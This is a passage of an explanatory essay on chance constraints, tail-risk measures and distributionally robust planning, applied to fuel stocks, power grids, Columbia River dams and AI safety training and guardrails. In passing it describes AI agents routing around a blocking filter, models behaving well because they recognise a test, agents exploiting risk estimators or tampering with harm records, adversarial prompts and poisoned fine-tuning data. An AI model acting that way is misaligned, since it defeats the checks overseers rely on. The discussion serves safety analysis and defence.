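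In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose a requirement that depends less on the scale. They compare a new model with a reference model and require first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the new model exceeds any given level of harm no more often than the reference does. Stretching the scale doesn't affect this, because the answers stay in the same order from least to most harmful. They also developed a version that gives more weight to some quantiles, to control a broad class of tail measures. But the requirement only limits harm relative to the reference, so if the reference model gives fatal advice in 1% of answers, the new one may do so too.

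A company that can sort harms into classes but can't put numbers on them could also use a separate chance constraint for each class. It might allow misleading answers at most 1% of the time, answers that could put someone in hospital at most 0.01% of the time, and answers that could kill someone at most one time in a million. This treats B's large losses differently from A's small ones without anyone having to decide how many misleading answers equal one death.

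### How little data the tail provides

With 1,000 graded answers and ε = 0.01, the estimate of CVaR is the average of only the ten worst answers. One unusually bad answer can change it a lot, and the sample may not contain one. Suppose policy C has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100,000 on each answer and otherwise loses nothing. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of missing this loss, in which case the estimated CVaR is zero.

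The true CVaR of C over the worst 5% of cases is 0.0001 × 100,000/0.05 = 200, the same as B's. So even an exact tail average can fail to show that C's worst case is 100 times larger than B's. A smaller ε would show the difference, since at ε = 0.0001 B has a CVaR of 1,000 and C has a CVaR of 100,000. But estimating a tail that thin takes far more than 10,000 cases.

The shortage of tail data also slows systems that learn as they run. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a controller that tightens or loosens a filter after each answer, according to how harmful the answer was. It works even if an adversary chooses the prompts. After T answers, the CVaR of the harm so far exceeds its target by at most a constant divided by √T. The error of comparable methods for average harm shrinks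 faster, in proportion to 1/T. Chen, Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of learning about rare events.

The constant also matters. For harm scores between 0 and 1, the figures in the proof guarantee an excess of at most 0.1 only after roughly 100,000 answers when the constraint covers the worst 10% of answers, and after more than a million when it covers the worst 5%. These are worst-case bounds, so the controller probably does better on ordinary traffic, but a company couldn't promise that in advance. The company would also have to score every answer.

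### Training on the worst answers

Besides filtering answers, developers can train the model itself to improve its worst ones. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared models trained to improve different shares of their worst answers. Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model with 70 million parameters. In one task, they trained it to avoid 19 categories of harm. The table gives average safety scores for the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers, where higher scores mean safer answers.

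| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Risk level stated in the prompt, no training | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The two models trained for a fixed share used the earlier method from *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models*. Training on the worst 90% is close to ordinary training on the average, and left the worst fifth of answers much less safe than the rest. Training on the worst 10% nearly closed that gap and didn't lower the broader average. The adjustable model takes the share as an input, so a developer can make it more or less cautious without retraining. It uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, and a small neural network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and risk level.

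Caution may lower overall performance more on other tasks. When the goal was to complete film reviews positively, training on the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% raised the score over the worst fifth of answers from 0.29 to 0.66, but lowered the score over the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79. Scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so the drop could be due to chance.

The safety scores came from an automatic cost model, so they have the scale problem too. As a check, Liu and colleagues had a separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, judge the safety of the answers. At the 20% level, a model trained for that share won 56.4% of its comparisons with the adjustable model, and the best of five models trained for other shares won 41.5%.

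Their training objective also defines the tail in a way that a company might not expect, by averaging over the worst answers to each prompt and then over prompts. Of the two chatbot models described earlier, the first gives a harmful answer 1% of the time on any prompt, and the second always gives one on the same 1% of prompts. If a harmful answer counts as 1, the first model averages 0.05 over the worst 20% of answers to each prompt. The second averages 1 on its bad prompts and 0 on the rest, which is 0.01 overall. The second model therefore scores as five times safer, although both are harmful equally often. Pooling all the answers before taking the worst 20% would give 0.05 for both.

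## Allowing for an unknown or changing distribution

The oil supplier's stock of 116,400 barrels keeps the chance of a shortage to 5% only if demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100,000 barrels and a standard deviation of 10,000. If the true mean is 105,000, the same stock runs short in about 13% of winters. If the mean is right but the standard deviation is 15,000, it runs short in about 14%. The supplier can't detect either mistake from the calculation, because p is a probability under the reference distribution and applies to real winters only if they follow that distribution.

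A planner who doesn't trust any single distribution can require the constraint to hold for a whole collection of them, called an ambiguity set. The result is a distributionally robust constraint:

P(g(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ p, for every distribution P in the ambiguity set

The planner then only has to be right that the true distribution is in the set. A larger set makes this more likely but also makes the plan less efficient. Planners can build the set from a known mean and variance, add assumptions about the distribution's shape, or include every distribution close enough to past data.

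### The margin from a mean and a variance

Suppose the supplier knows the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand and nothing else. Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality that Hillier fell back on, gives the margin. Let Y = (ξ − μ)/σ, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and choose any positive k and t. Whenever Y is at least k, (Y + t)² is at least (k + t)². A quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level, so

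P(Y ≥ k) ≤ E[(Y + t)²]/(k + t)² = (1 + t²)/(k + t)²

This holds for every t, and t = 1/k gives the lowest bound, 1/(1 + k²). Setting that equal to ε and solving for k gives the margin in standard deviations:

k = √((1 − ε)/ε)

At ε = 0.05, the margin is 4.36, compared with 1.64 for a normal distribution, and the supplier needs 143,600 barrels instead of 116,400. At ε = 0.01, the margin is 9.95 instead of 2.33, and the supplier needs 199,500 barrels instead of 123,300.

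No smaller margin would be safe for every distribution with this mean and standard deviation. Suppose demand is 97,700 barrels in 95% of winters and 143,600 in the other 5%. This distribution has the assumed mean and standard deviation, and a supplier with slightly less than 143,600 barrels would run short in 5% of winters. A small adjustment to the distribution would raise the chance of a shortage above 5%.

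Real demand is unlikely to jump between two values like this. The supplier might reasonably assume that its distribution has a single peak, with probability falling away on both sides of the most likely value. If 5% of the probability then lies far from the mean, some must also lie in between, so the margin can be smaller. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (Roald, Oldewurtel and colleagues, 2015) gives the formulas, which for single-peaked distributions hold when ε is at most one sixth.

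| What the planner assumes | Margin in standard deviations | At ε = 0.05 | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Normal quantile | 1.64 | 2.33 |
| Single peak, symmetric | √(2/(9ε)) | 2.11 | 4.71 |
| Single peak | √(4/(9ε) − 1) | 2.81 | 6.59 |
| Mean and variance only | √((1 − ε)/ε) | 4.36 | 9.95 |

For small ε, the Cantelli margin shrinks by about a third if the distribution is assumed to have a single peak, and by more than half if it is also assumed to be symmetric. But all three robust margins grow roughly in proportion to 1/√ε, far faster than the margin for a normal distribution. Making violations 100 times rarer therefore takes about ten times the robust margin.

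### What the margins cost on a power grid

Roald and colleagues tested these assumptions on a 118-bus grid, using forecast errors from the Austrian transmission operator. The data had 2,207 hourly samples for 54 buses, which they scaled to a standard deviation of 20% of the forecast load. Each line or generator limit could be violated with probability at most 10%, including after the loss of any one line or generator. They computed the cheapest schedule under each assumption and tested it on the samples. The table gives average violation rates for the active limits, the ones that constrained the schedule.

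| What the planner assumes | Margin at ε = 0.10 | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 1.28 | Below 10% |
| Single peak, symmetric | 1.49 | 7% |
| Single peak | 1.86 | 3% |
| Mean and covariance only | 3.00 | 0.25% |

Generation cost more under the three robust assumptions than under the normal one, and the schedule based only on the mean and covariance was the most expensive. Its operator would be paying for a violation rate one-fortieth of the one allowed. At a smaller ε, such as 1%, margins this wide may leave no workable schedule. But ignoring the uncertainty was worse: a schedule with no margin broke some limits in 80% of the samples.

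Assuming a normal distribution worked surprisingly well. A statistical test rejected the assumption for most of the limits, yet no limit was violated in more than 11% of samples. This is probably because the flow on each line combines errors from many buses, and sums of many weakly related errors tend towards a normal distribution.

Roald and colleagues also tried Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails, and violation rates rose above 15%. For the same standard deviation, a heavy-tailed distribution also has more of its probability near the centre, so at ε = 0.10 it gives a smaller margin than the normal distribution does. It gives a larger margin only when ε is below about 0.03.

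They recommend assuming a normal distribution where ε is a guideline and a single-peaked one where ε is a strict limit. That seems sensible for a grid with many sources of error. But they calculated the mean and covariance from the same samples they used for the test, so the results don't show how the margins perform when those estimates are wrong. Cantelli's inequality doesn't protect against errors in those estimates either.

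### Distance from the data

More data doesn't help a planner who uses only the mean and variance. Even with a million winters on record, the margin at ε = 0.05 would still be 4.36 standard deviations. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018) make this objection to sets of distributions based on moments such as the mean and variance in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*. They study sets that can shrink around the data as it accumulates.

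One way to build such a set is to limit how far a distribution may reweight the cases already observed. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) defines the set as all distributions whose φ-divergence from a reference distribution is at most r. A φ-divergence measures how much the probabilities in two distributions differ. For the best-known φ-divergence, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the robust constraint is equivalent to an ordinary chance constraint with a smaller ε. With r = 0.041, for example, a planner who wants at most 5% violations under every distribution in the set must allow at most 1% under the reference distribution.

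This method can't allow for anything that isn't in the data. Suppose the medicine chatbot gave no harmful answers to 1,000 logged questions. If the reference distribution is the log itself, every distribution in the set assigns zero probability to harmful answers, however large r is.

A Wasserstein ball avoids this by letting cases move to new values. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest possible total, over all ways of turning one into the other, of the probability moved times the distance it moves. The ball contains every distribution within a distance θ of the data's distribution.

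Suppose the supplier has records of 20 winters, in which the three highest demands were 122,000, 119,000 and 115,000 barrels, and holds 125,000 barrels. With θ = 500 barrels, the total budget for moving the 20 winters is 10,000 barrels. Chen and colleagues explain that the worst distribution in the ball spends this budget greedily, moving the cases nearest the limit first:

1. Raising the highest demand to the limit costs 3,000 barrels.
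2. Raising the next one costs 6,000, which leaves 1,000.
3. Raising the third would cost 10,000, so the remaining budget moves a tenth of its probability.

The worst-case probability of a shortage is therefore 2.1/20, or 10.5%, even though the supplier would not have run short in any recorded winter. To keep it to 5%, the supplier needs 132,000 barrels, because moving just the highest demand to the limit then uses the whole budget. In general, the ε share of past cases closest to the limit must be at least θ/ε from it on average. For the same radius, reducing ε from 5% to 1% makes this required distance five times as long.

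With a suitable radius, the ball contains the true distribution with high confidence, and the radius can shrink as data accumulates. Using the ball makes the computation harder. Chen and colleagues rewrote the problem in a form that standard software can solve, but this form includes yes-or-no variables, which can make large problems slow to solve. They also found that two common approximations, CVaR and the union bound, can give much worse plans than the exact method.

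The method also requires a meaningful distance between cases, which barrels provide but questions to a chatbot don't. Changing "adult" to "infant" in a question alters one word but may make a safe answer dangerous, so the number of words changed would be a poor measure of how far a question is from causing harm.

### Four dams on the Columbia River

In all of these sets, the possible distributions stay the same whatever the planner decides. On a river with several dams, the operator's decisions can change the uncertainty itself. Water released upstream arrives at the next dam hours later, and the inflow there becomes harder to predict as the release grows. The constraint then has a distribution that depends on the decision x:

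Pₓ(g(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ p

Cohn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Coordination of Cascaded Hydropower under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, modeled this for the four lowest dams on the Columbia River in the US Pacific Northwest. For each dam, the variance of the inflow forecast is

σ² = ω + α · (last forecast error)² + γ · (earlier release upstream)

The parameters ω, α and γ were estimated from hourly records for 2018 to 2025. The effect of releases, γ, was positive at the three downstream dams and zero at the uppermost dam, which has no modeled dam above it. Between 92% and 95% of past forecast errors fell within the model's 95% range, depending on the dam. At 92%, errors fall outside the range 8% of the time instead of 5%, or about 1.6 times as often as the model implies, so even this model's range is slightly too narrow at some dams.

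They then simulated a controller over the water year from October 2023 to September 2024. Every hour, it used an updated forecast to plan the next 24 hours. In each hour, all four reservoirs had to be within their limits at the same time, with probability 1 − ε. A second controller used the same method but assumed that forecast errors had a constant variance.

Cohn and colleagues measured violations by adding up how far each reservoir fell below its minimum volume in every hour. Modeling the effect of releases reduced this total by 13.4% to 34.2%, depending on ε and on how closely the controller followed historical storage levels. It also raised generation by 5.9 to 12.8 gigawatt-hours, less than 0.1% of the annual total, so the improvement in safety did not reduce output.

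A comparison of several controllers at ε = 0.05 used the union bound instead of the exact joint constraint so that their margins would be comparable.

| Controller | Total violations (million m³) |
|---|---|
| No allowance for uncertainty | 4,428 |
| Chance constraint, constant variance | 1,771 |
| Chance constraint, variance depends on releases | 1,365 |

The ordinary chance constraint removed 60% of the violations, and modeling the effect of releases removed 23% of the rest. The real gain could be smaller, because the simulation drew forecast errors from a normal distribution, as the controllers assumed, and the simulated year was part of the data used to fit the model.

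AI agents raise the same problem when a safeguard changes what they do next. If a filter blocks an agent from deleting a file, the agent may try to overwrite it instead. Logs from before the filter existed contain few such attempts, so they are a poor basis for predicting the violation rate with the filter in place. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) makes this point about safeguards that check an agent's actions before they run. Calibration on past cases can certify such a check if the distribution is fixed. Once blocking changes which actions the agent later proposes, data collected without blocking may not show the trade-off between false alarms and missed violations.

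### When the record goes out of date

A distribution can also change for reasons outside the planner's control. In 1922, negotiators for seven US states divided up the Colorado River's water using flow records from what turned out to be an unusually wet period. They allotted 15 million acre-feet a year, but since 2000 the river's natural flow has averaged around 12 million.

A modest change in the distribution can invalidate a guarantee. Suppose a reservoir's margin against low inflow is normally distributed, and average inflow then falls by one standard deviation. A 5% chance of a shortage rises to 26%, and a 1% chance rises to 9%.

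A Wasserstein ball can cover a change like this if its radius is large enough. Shifting a whole distribution by some distance puts it exactly that far from the original in Wasserstein distance, so a ball of radius θ includes any such shift of up to θ. But planners often choose θ to cover only sampling error, the error from having a limited number of observations. This error shrinks as the record grows, and so does a radius chosen this way. A planner with a century of data could then have very little protection against change, even though the oldest data may no longer apply.

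Cohn and colleagues deal with changing flows by updating their forecast every hour, which works for decisions that last an hour. A treaty or a dam lasts for decades, so its planners have to allow for change in advance, and they can't determine from past data alone how much change to expect.

### Bounding harm over all plausible theories

A planner for an AI system may be unsure about much more than an average or a variance. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has proposed treating whole theories of how the world works as uncertain, in order to build a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action an AI proposes and blocks those that are too risky. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, he argues that ordinary safety tests are only spot checks. Conditions may differ after deployment, attackers may try things the testers didn't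 think of, and an AI might behave well because it recognises the test.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk, the result may be lower than the correct estimate. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct one.

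Some theories fit the data much better than others, so the guardrail excludes the implausible ones. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule raises or lowers according to how well the theory predicted the data. The guardrail ranks the theories by the resulting posterior probability and keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

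Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the risk of an action under them is 0.1%, 1% and 20%, respectively. A guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 5% would allow this one if it used the average risk, which is about 1.3%. With α = 0.04, the guardrail keeps all three theories, uses the highest estimate, 20%, and blocks the action.

The main theorem applies if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of any proposed action never exceeds the highest estimate among the kept theories.

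The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability, which never rises on average as data comes in. The chance that this reciprocal ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior always stays above δ times its prior, and hence above α. When it does, the guardrail always keeps the true theory, because the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1.

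The guarantee doesn't require the data to come from a fixed distribution. If the data points are independent and identically distributed, a simpler rule eventually works. It uses the risk estimate of the single theory with the highest product of posterior probability and estimated risk. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data the rule needs before it works.

Both results assume that the true theory is on the list of candidates, with a prior probability above zero, and that the guardrail can calculate posteriors exactly. The first assumption also creates a practical problem, because the choice of α depends on the true theory's prior probability, which nobody knows. If that prior is one in a million and δ is 0.05, α must be below one in 20 million, so a theory with a posterior probability of one in ten million could block an action.

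A small experiment shows the effect of this caution. In each round, an agent chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and the game ended in an explosion if the reward was too high. There were 1,024 equally likely theories. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every option, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values worked about as well as averaging over the theories.

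With 1,024 theories, the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005. The agent probably did well only at values of α for which the theorem gives no guarantee. At large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of options that had a 50% chance of exploding.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among several open problems. Exact posteriors take too much computation for realistic theories, and a complete theory of the world is too large to work with. The guardrail would have to find the plausible theory under which harm is most likely before the proposed action could go ahead. Someone has to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event that can be assigned a probability. If neural networks do the estimating, an agent might learn to exploit their errors.

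One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data can show which is right. With a small enough α, the guardrail would keep both theories. If the true theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail could then block the first attempt to tamper.

Later work has developed the proposal without solving these problems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) made the posterior over theories a core feature of Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict the world instead of pursuing goals in it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, then proved a different kind of bound. It limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that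 would add more than a set amount to the risk of a specified harm even behind a guardrail:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

Suppose untrained, randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions.

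The bound follows from C and R by simple algebra, but neither can be computed in practice. A search for dangerous predictors could show that R is large but couldn't prove that it is small. The bound also measures harm by the ideal posterior instead of the truth, so it doesn't cover dangers that the data doesn't reveal. The 2024 theorem addressed the gap between the posterior and the truth, but it had to assume that the true theory is on the list.

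*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when it is uncertain enough that acting seems risky. The paper proves that the agent's own policy won't trigger any given event with a simple enough description before a mentor has done so. Neither this agent nor the 2024 guardrail has a version yet that a computer could run.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

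Someone trying to trick a chatbot looks for prompts that make it fail instead of picking them at random. If the chatbot always fails on the same few prompts, like the earlier model B, an attacker who finds one can keep using it and get a violation rate of 100%. If the company fixes the chatbot's responses to those prompts, the attacker looks for others. The distribution therefore depends on the company's decisions, as it did on the Columbia, but here attackers choose the new inputs because those inputs cause harm.

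Most ambiguity sets don't help. A set that only reweights logged questions excludes any new attack. A Wasserstein ball limits how far the distribution can move on average, whereas an attacker can put all of the probability on a single prompt. The set has to include every distribution over the inputs an attacker could send, and the worst of these puts all its weight on the worst input. The constraint becomes

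P(violation | q) ≤ ε, for every permitted input q

The probability is now only over the model's own random choice of words. At ε = 0.01, model B therefore fails, while model A passes because it has a 1% violation rate on every prompt. This guarantee holds no matter who is asking or what they know about the model, but it covers only a single attempt, so the number of attempts still needs a cap.

Charnes and Cooper's team gave up on a worst-case model for heating oil because it treated the weather as a malevolent opponent. That objection doesn't apply to a chatbot's attackers, who really are opponents. Cost is still an objection, though. Roald and colleagues note that worst-case methods for power grids often give very conservative and expensive schedules.

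How much performance a controller loses by guarding against the worst case depends on what that worst case includes. Cohn and colleagues also tested a controller that had to withstand every forecast error within 2.23 standard deviations. Its total violations were 1,815 million cubic metres, close to the 1,771 million of the ordinary chance constraint. They had chosen that range to cover natural errors 95% of the time, and natural errors rarely go much further. A range chosen this way may not cover an attacker's inputs, because an attacker has no reason to stay within the range of ordinary users.

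Random testing can't establish a worst-case statement about free text, because there are too many possible prompts to try. The company could instead restrict the inputs. If customers choose from a menu of 500 questions, the company can test each one many times. It could also limit what the system can do. No prompt can make an agent delete backups if it doesn't have permission to, provided the permission system is secure.

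Ray identifies which rules a check on an agent's actions can enforce without exception, assuming the facts the check relies on are correct. If attackers can disguise an action to a limited extent, the check needs an extra safety margin, and calibration on harmless cases alone no longer supports the certificate.

Bengio's 2024 bound is also worst-case in this sense, since it covers every proposed action, including one that an attacker has prompted. But this holds only if the calculations are exact. If a neural network estimates the risk, an attacker could cause it to give a wrong estimate, and the guarantee in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues does not cover adversarial queries.

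The company with the medicine chatbot therefore needs separate promises for customers and attackers. It can promise that 99% of answers to ordinary customers are acceptable and check this against real traffic. For attackers, it should promise only what holds for every prompt, such as that the chatbot can't reveal other customers' records because it has no access to them. It can also report how often a team of testers got past its safeguards in a given number of attempts. That is useful evidence about those testers and attempts, but a more skilled attacker may succeed more often.

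## Building a chance constraint into an AI model

*Safe RLHF* (2023) set the pattern for the usual approach in AI training, which limits average harm. Its method scores each answer with a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, which gives unsafe answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. The language model then learns to maximise

reward − λ · cost

λ (lambda) is the adjustable weight on the cost penalty. The method raises λ when a moving average of recent costs is above the limit of zero and lowers it when the average is below.

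*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that a limit on each answer is hard to enforce with neural networks because the cost of every possible answer would have to stay below zero. Many researchers therefore relax it to a limit on the average, or expected, cost.

Current methods can apply the same limit without retraining the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes a system that generates several answers to each question and delivers the one with the highest reward − λ · cost. Suppose one answer has reward 5 and cost 4, and another has reward 3 and cost 0. With λ = 0, the system picks the first. With λ = 0.6, the value found for Llama 3.2 3B, the scores are 2.6 and 3, so it picks the second. Average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search on a small set of prompts can find the lowest λ that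 meets the limit. This works only if the system scores whole answers. If it steers the model word by word, the calibrated λ is a rule of thumb that doesn't enforce the limit exactly.

### What a limit on average cost leaves uncontrolled

Safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset unsafe ones in the average. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets the limit even though the second answer is unsafe. With these two costs, up to two thirds of a model's answers could be unsafe without the average exceeding zero.

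The same pattern appeared in trained models. The table shows the scores a cost model gave to answers from Llama 3.2 3B on a set of test prompts.

| Training | Average cost | Answers within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| Peng and colleagues' method | −12.43 | 91.5% |

Safe RLHF met its constraint comfortably, but nearly a quarter of the answers were over the limit. Because the constraint applies to the average, it stops pushing training to improve those answers once the average is low enough.

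Peng and colleagues replaced each cost with max(cost, 0), so a very safe answer counts the same as one exactly at the limit. Their average is the excess that an integrated chance constraint caps. Here the cap is zero, so meeting it would mean that no answer is over the limit. Training didn't reach zero, partly because they capped λ to keep it from growing too fast. The violation rate fell a lot, to 8.5%, but they didn't choose that rate in advance, and the method has no setting for requesting 5% or 1%.

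Chittepu and colleagues also had to weaken their requirement that a new model exceed any given level of harm no more often than a reference model does. Their training constraint adds up how far the new model's cost falls below the reference's at each quantile, and requires the total to reach a set level. Quantiles where the new model is worse don't reduce the total. A model could therefore meet the constraint by making its mild answers milder while its worst answers got worse. They acknowledge that the measure alone doesn't show that a model meets the original requirement.

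### High confidence in an average

A method can have a probability in its guarantee and still limit only the average. The procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, called HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Set aside part of the prompts for a safety test.
2. Train the model on the rest, under a deliberately strict constraint: the average cost plus a margin must be within the limit. The margin is larger when costs vary more or when fewer answers are available.
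3. Generate answers to the reserved prompts and compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost.
4. Return the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found" and leave the developer to decide what to do, such as going back to the original model.

The guarantee is

P(average cost of the returned model ≤ limit) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is taken over the data used for training and testing, and returning no model counts as safe. With δ = 0.1, the procedure returns a model whose average cost is over the limit at most one time in ten. It doesn't guarantee that at most one answer in ten is harmful. Suppose the test uses 4,000 answers with an average cost of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 8. The 90% upper bound is about −0.3 + 1.28 × 8/√4,000 = −0.14, so the model passes. If the costs are normally distributed, nearly half of its answers are over the limit.

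In practice, the models did much better than the guarantee required. The cost model classified between 97% and 99% of their answers as safe. In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and δ = 0.1, the procedure never returned a model that broke the limit on average cost. In tests of stricter limits on Llama 3.2 3B, with one run for each, HC-RLHF met every limit, down to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The proof assumes that the average test cost is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users send the same mix of prompts as in training.

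A developer could use the same procedure for a chance constraint by scoring each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. The average is then the violation rate, and the limit is ε. The test would need a different confidence bound, because the one used here is unreliable for rare events. With the current bound, if no answer in the sample is harmful, the standard deviation is zero and the model passes, however few answers were tested.

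### Limiting how often fine-tuning does damage

Fine-tuning a safe model for a new task can weaken its safety, especially if someone has slipped harmful examples into the data. Entesari and Fazlyab addressed this problem by building a chance constraint into training.

Their constraint uses a fixed set of safety examples, each a prompt with a safe answer. For each example, they measure how much less likely the new model is to give that answer than the reference model, which is the model before fine-tuning:

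Δ = ln(probability under the reference model) − ln(probability under the new model)

If Δ is 0, fine-tuning hasn't changed the answer's probability. If Δ is 0.1, the probability has fallen by about 9.5%. The constraint allows Δ to exceed a threshold τ for at most a share ε of the examples. In the paper, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, so at most 5% of the safe answers may lose more than about 9.5% of their probability. This is strict for long answers, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). An answer of 100 tokens reaches the threshold if each token becomes only 0.1% less likely on average.

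Training adjusts a model's weights by following slopes, but a count of violations has no useful slope because it stays the same as Δ rises from 0.02 to 0.09 and then jumps at 0.1. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replaced the count with a surrogate, the ramp described earlier, which here is max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0). With β = 10 and τ = 0.1, this simplifies to max(10Δ, 0).

| Δ | Counts as a violation | Ramp |
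|---|---|---|
| Below 0 (the safe answer became more likely) | no | 0 |
| 0 | no | 0 |
| 0.05 | no | 0.5 |
| 0.1 (the threshold) | no | 1 |
| 0.2 | yes | 2 |
| 1 | yes | 10 |

As shown earlier, keeping the ramp's average at or below 0.05 limits the CVaR, so at most 5% of the examples can be violations.

At these settings, the ramp's average is ten times the average of max(Δ, 0), so the constraint requires the average loss, counting gains as zero, to be at most 0.005. This is much stricter than the 5% count. The constraint would fail if every example had a Δ of 0.006, even though there would be no violations, or if 1% of the examples had a Δ of 0.6 and the rest had a Δ of zero. It also limits larger losses: at most 2.5% of the examples can have a Δ above 0.2, and at most 0.5% can have one above 1. Although the constraint limits an average, gains on some examples can't offset losses on others.

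Reinforcement learning doesn't need a surrogate, because it needs only a score for each sampled answer, and the score can be 1 or 0. But violations are rare. If 1% of answers are violations, about half of all batches of 64 answers contain none, and the model can't learn what to avoid from those batches.

### Correcting each training step

Safe RLHF raises λ only after average cost has gone over the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab instead check every training step before taking it. The constraint is that the ramp's average must be at most ε. Suppose ε is 0.05, the average is 0.03, and the next step would raise it to 0.08. The method changes the step just enough that the average rises only to 0.05. If the average is already 0.05, the step may not raise it at all, and if it is 0.06, the step must lower it by 0.01. The method leaves steps that already meet these conditions unchanged.

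In symbols, L is the fine-tuning loss, and ∇L and ∇g are the directions in which L and g rise fastest. An ordinary step follows −∇L. The corrected direction is

d = −∇L − λ∇g, where λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g·∇L)/‖∇g‖²)

This is the direction d closest to −∇L that satisfies ∇g·d ≤ −κg. The number κ (kappa) sets how fast the model may use up its remaining allowance. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to 1 divided by the step size, which lets one step use all of the remaining allowance, as in the example above.

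The correction roughly doubles the time per step, from 137 to 282 milliseconds in one test. A version that needs less computation, which adjusts a multiplier in the usual way, left a somewhat larger number of harmful answers than the correction did on two of three tasks and about the same number on the third.

The guarantee holds only if g and its slope are exact, but computing them on all 5,000 safety examples at every step would be very slow. Entesari and Fazlyab estimated them from ten examples at a time. Suppose 5% of the examples have a Δ of 0.2 and the rest have a Δ of zero. The ramp then averages 0.1, twice the cap. But about 60% of random batches of ten contain none of those 5%, so the method estimates an average of zero and makes no correction. In the other batches, the estimate is at least 0.2, and the correction is too large. These errors may roughly cancel out over many steps,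 but the constraint no longer holds at each step.

Entesari and Fazlyab suggest allowing for this noise by adding a buffer to the estimate, but they don't give a value for it. They also don't report the finished models' violation rate in either the main text or the appendices, so we don't know whether the models satisfied the 5% constraint. The rate would be easy to measure by running each finished model once over the 5,000 examples.

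### Results with poisoned data

Entesari and Fazlyab first trained each model on the 5,000 safety examples to produce the reference model. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half from a new task and half harmful questions and answers. Finally, they gave the model 700 other harmful prompts and counted an answer as harmful if a moderation model scored it above 0.4. The table gives the share of harmful answers when the new task was SST-2, judging whether a film review is positive or negative.

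| Model | Original | Reference | Fine-tuned, no defence | Fine-tuned, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43% | 35% | 55% | 34% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43% | 55% | 67% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 79% | 91% | 78% |

The constraint kept harm at the reference model's level in all three cases, and the models still learned the task. Accuracy for Qwen-3.5-4B was 95.7%, compared with 97.3% without a defence. As the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 50%, the share of harmful answers rose only from 31% to 34% with the constraint, compared with 43% to 55% without it.

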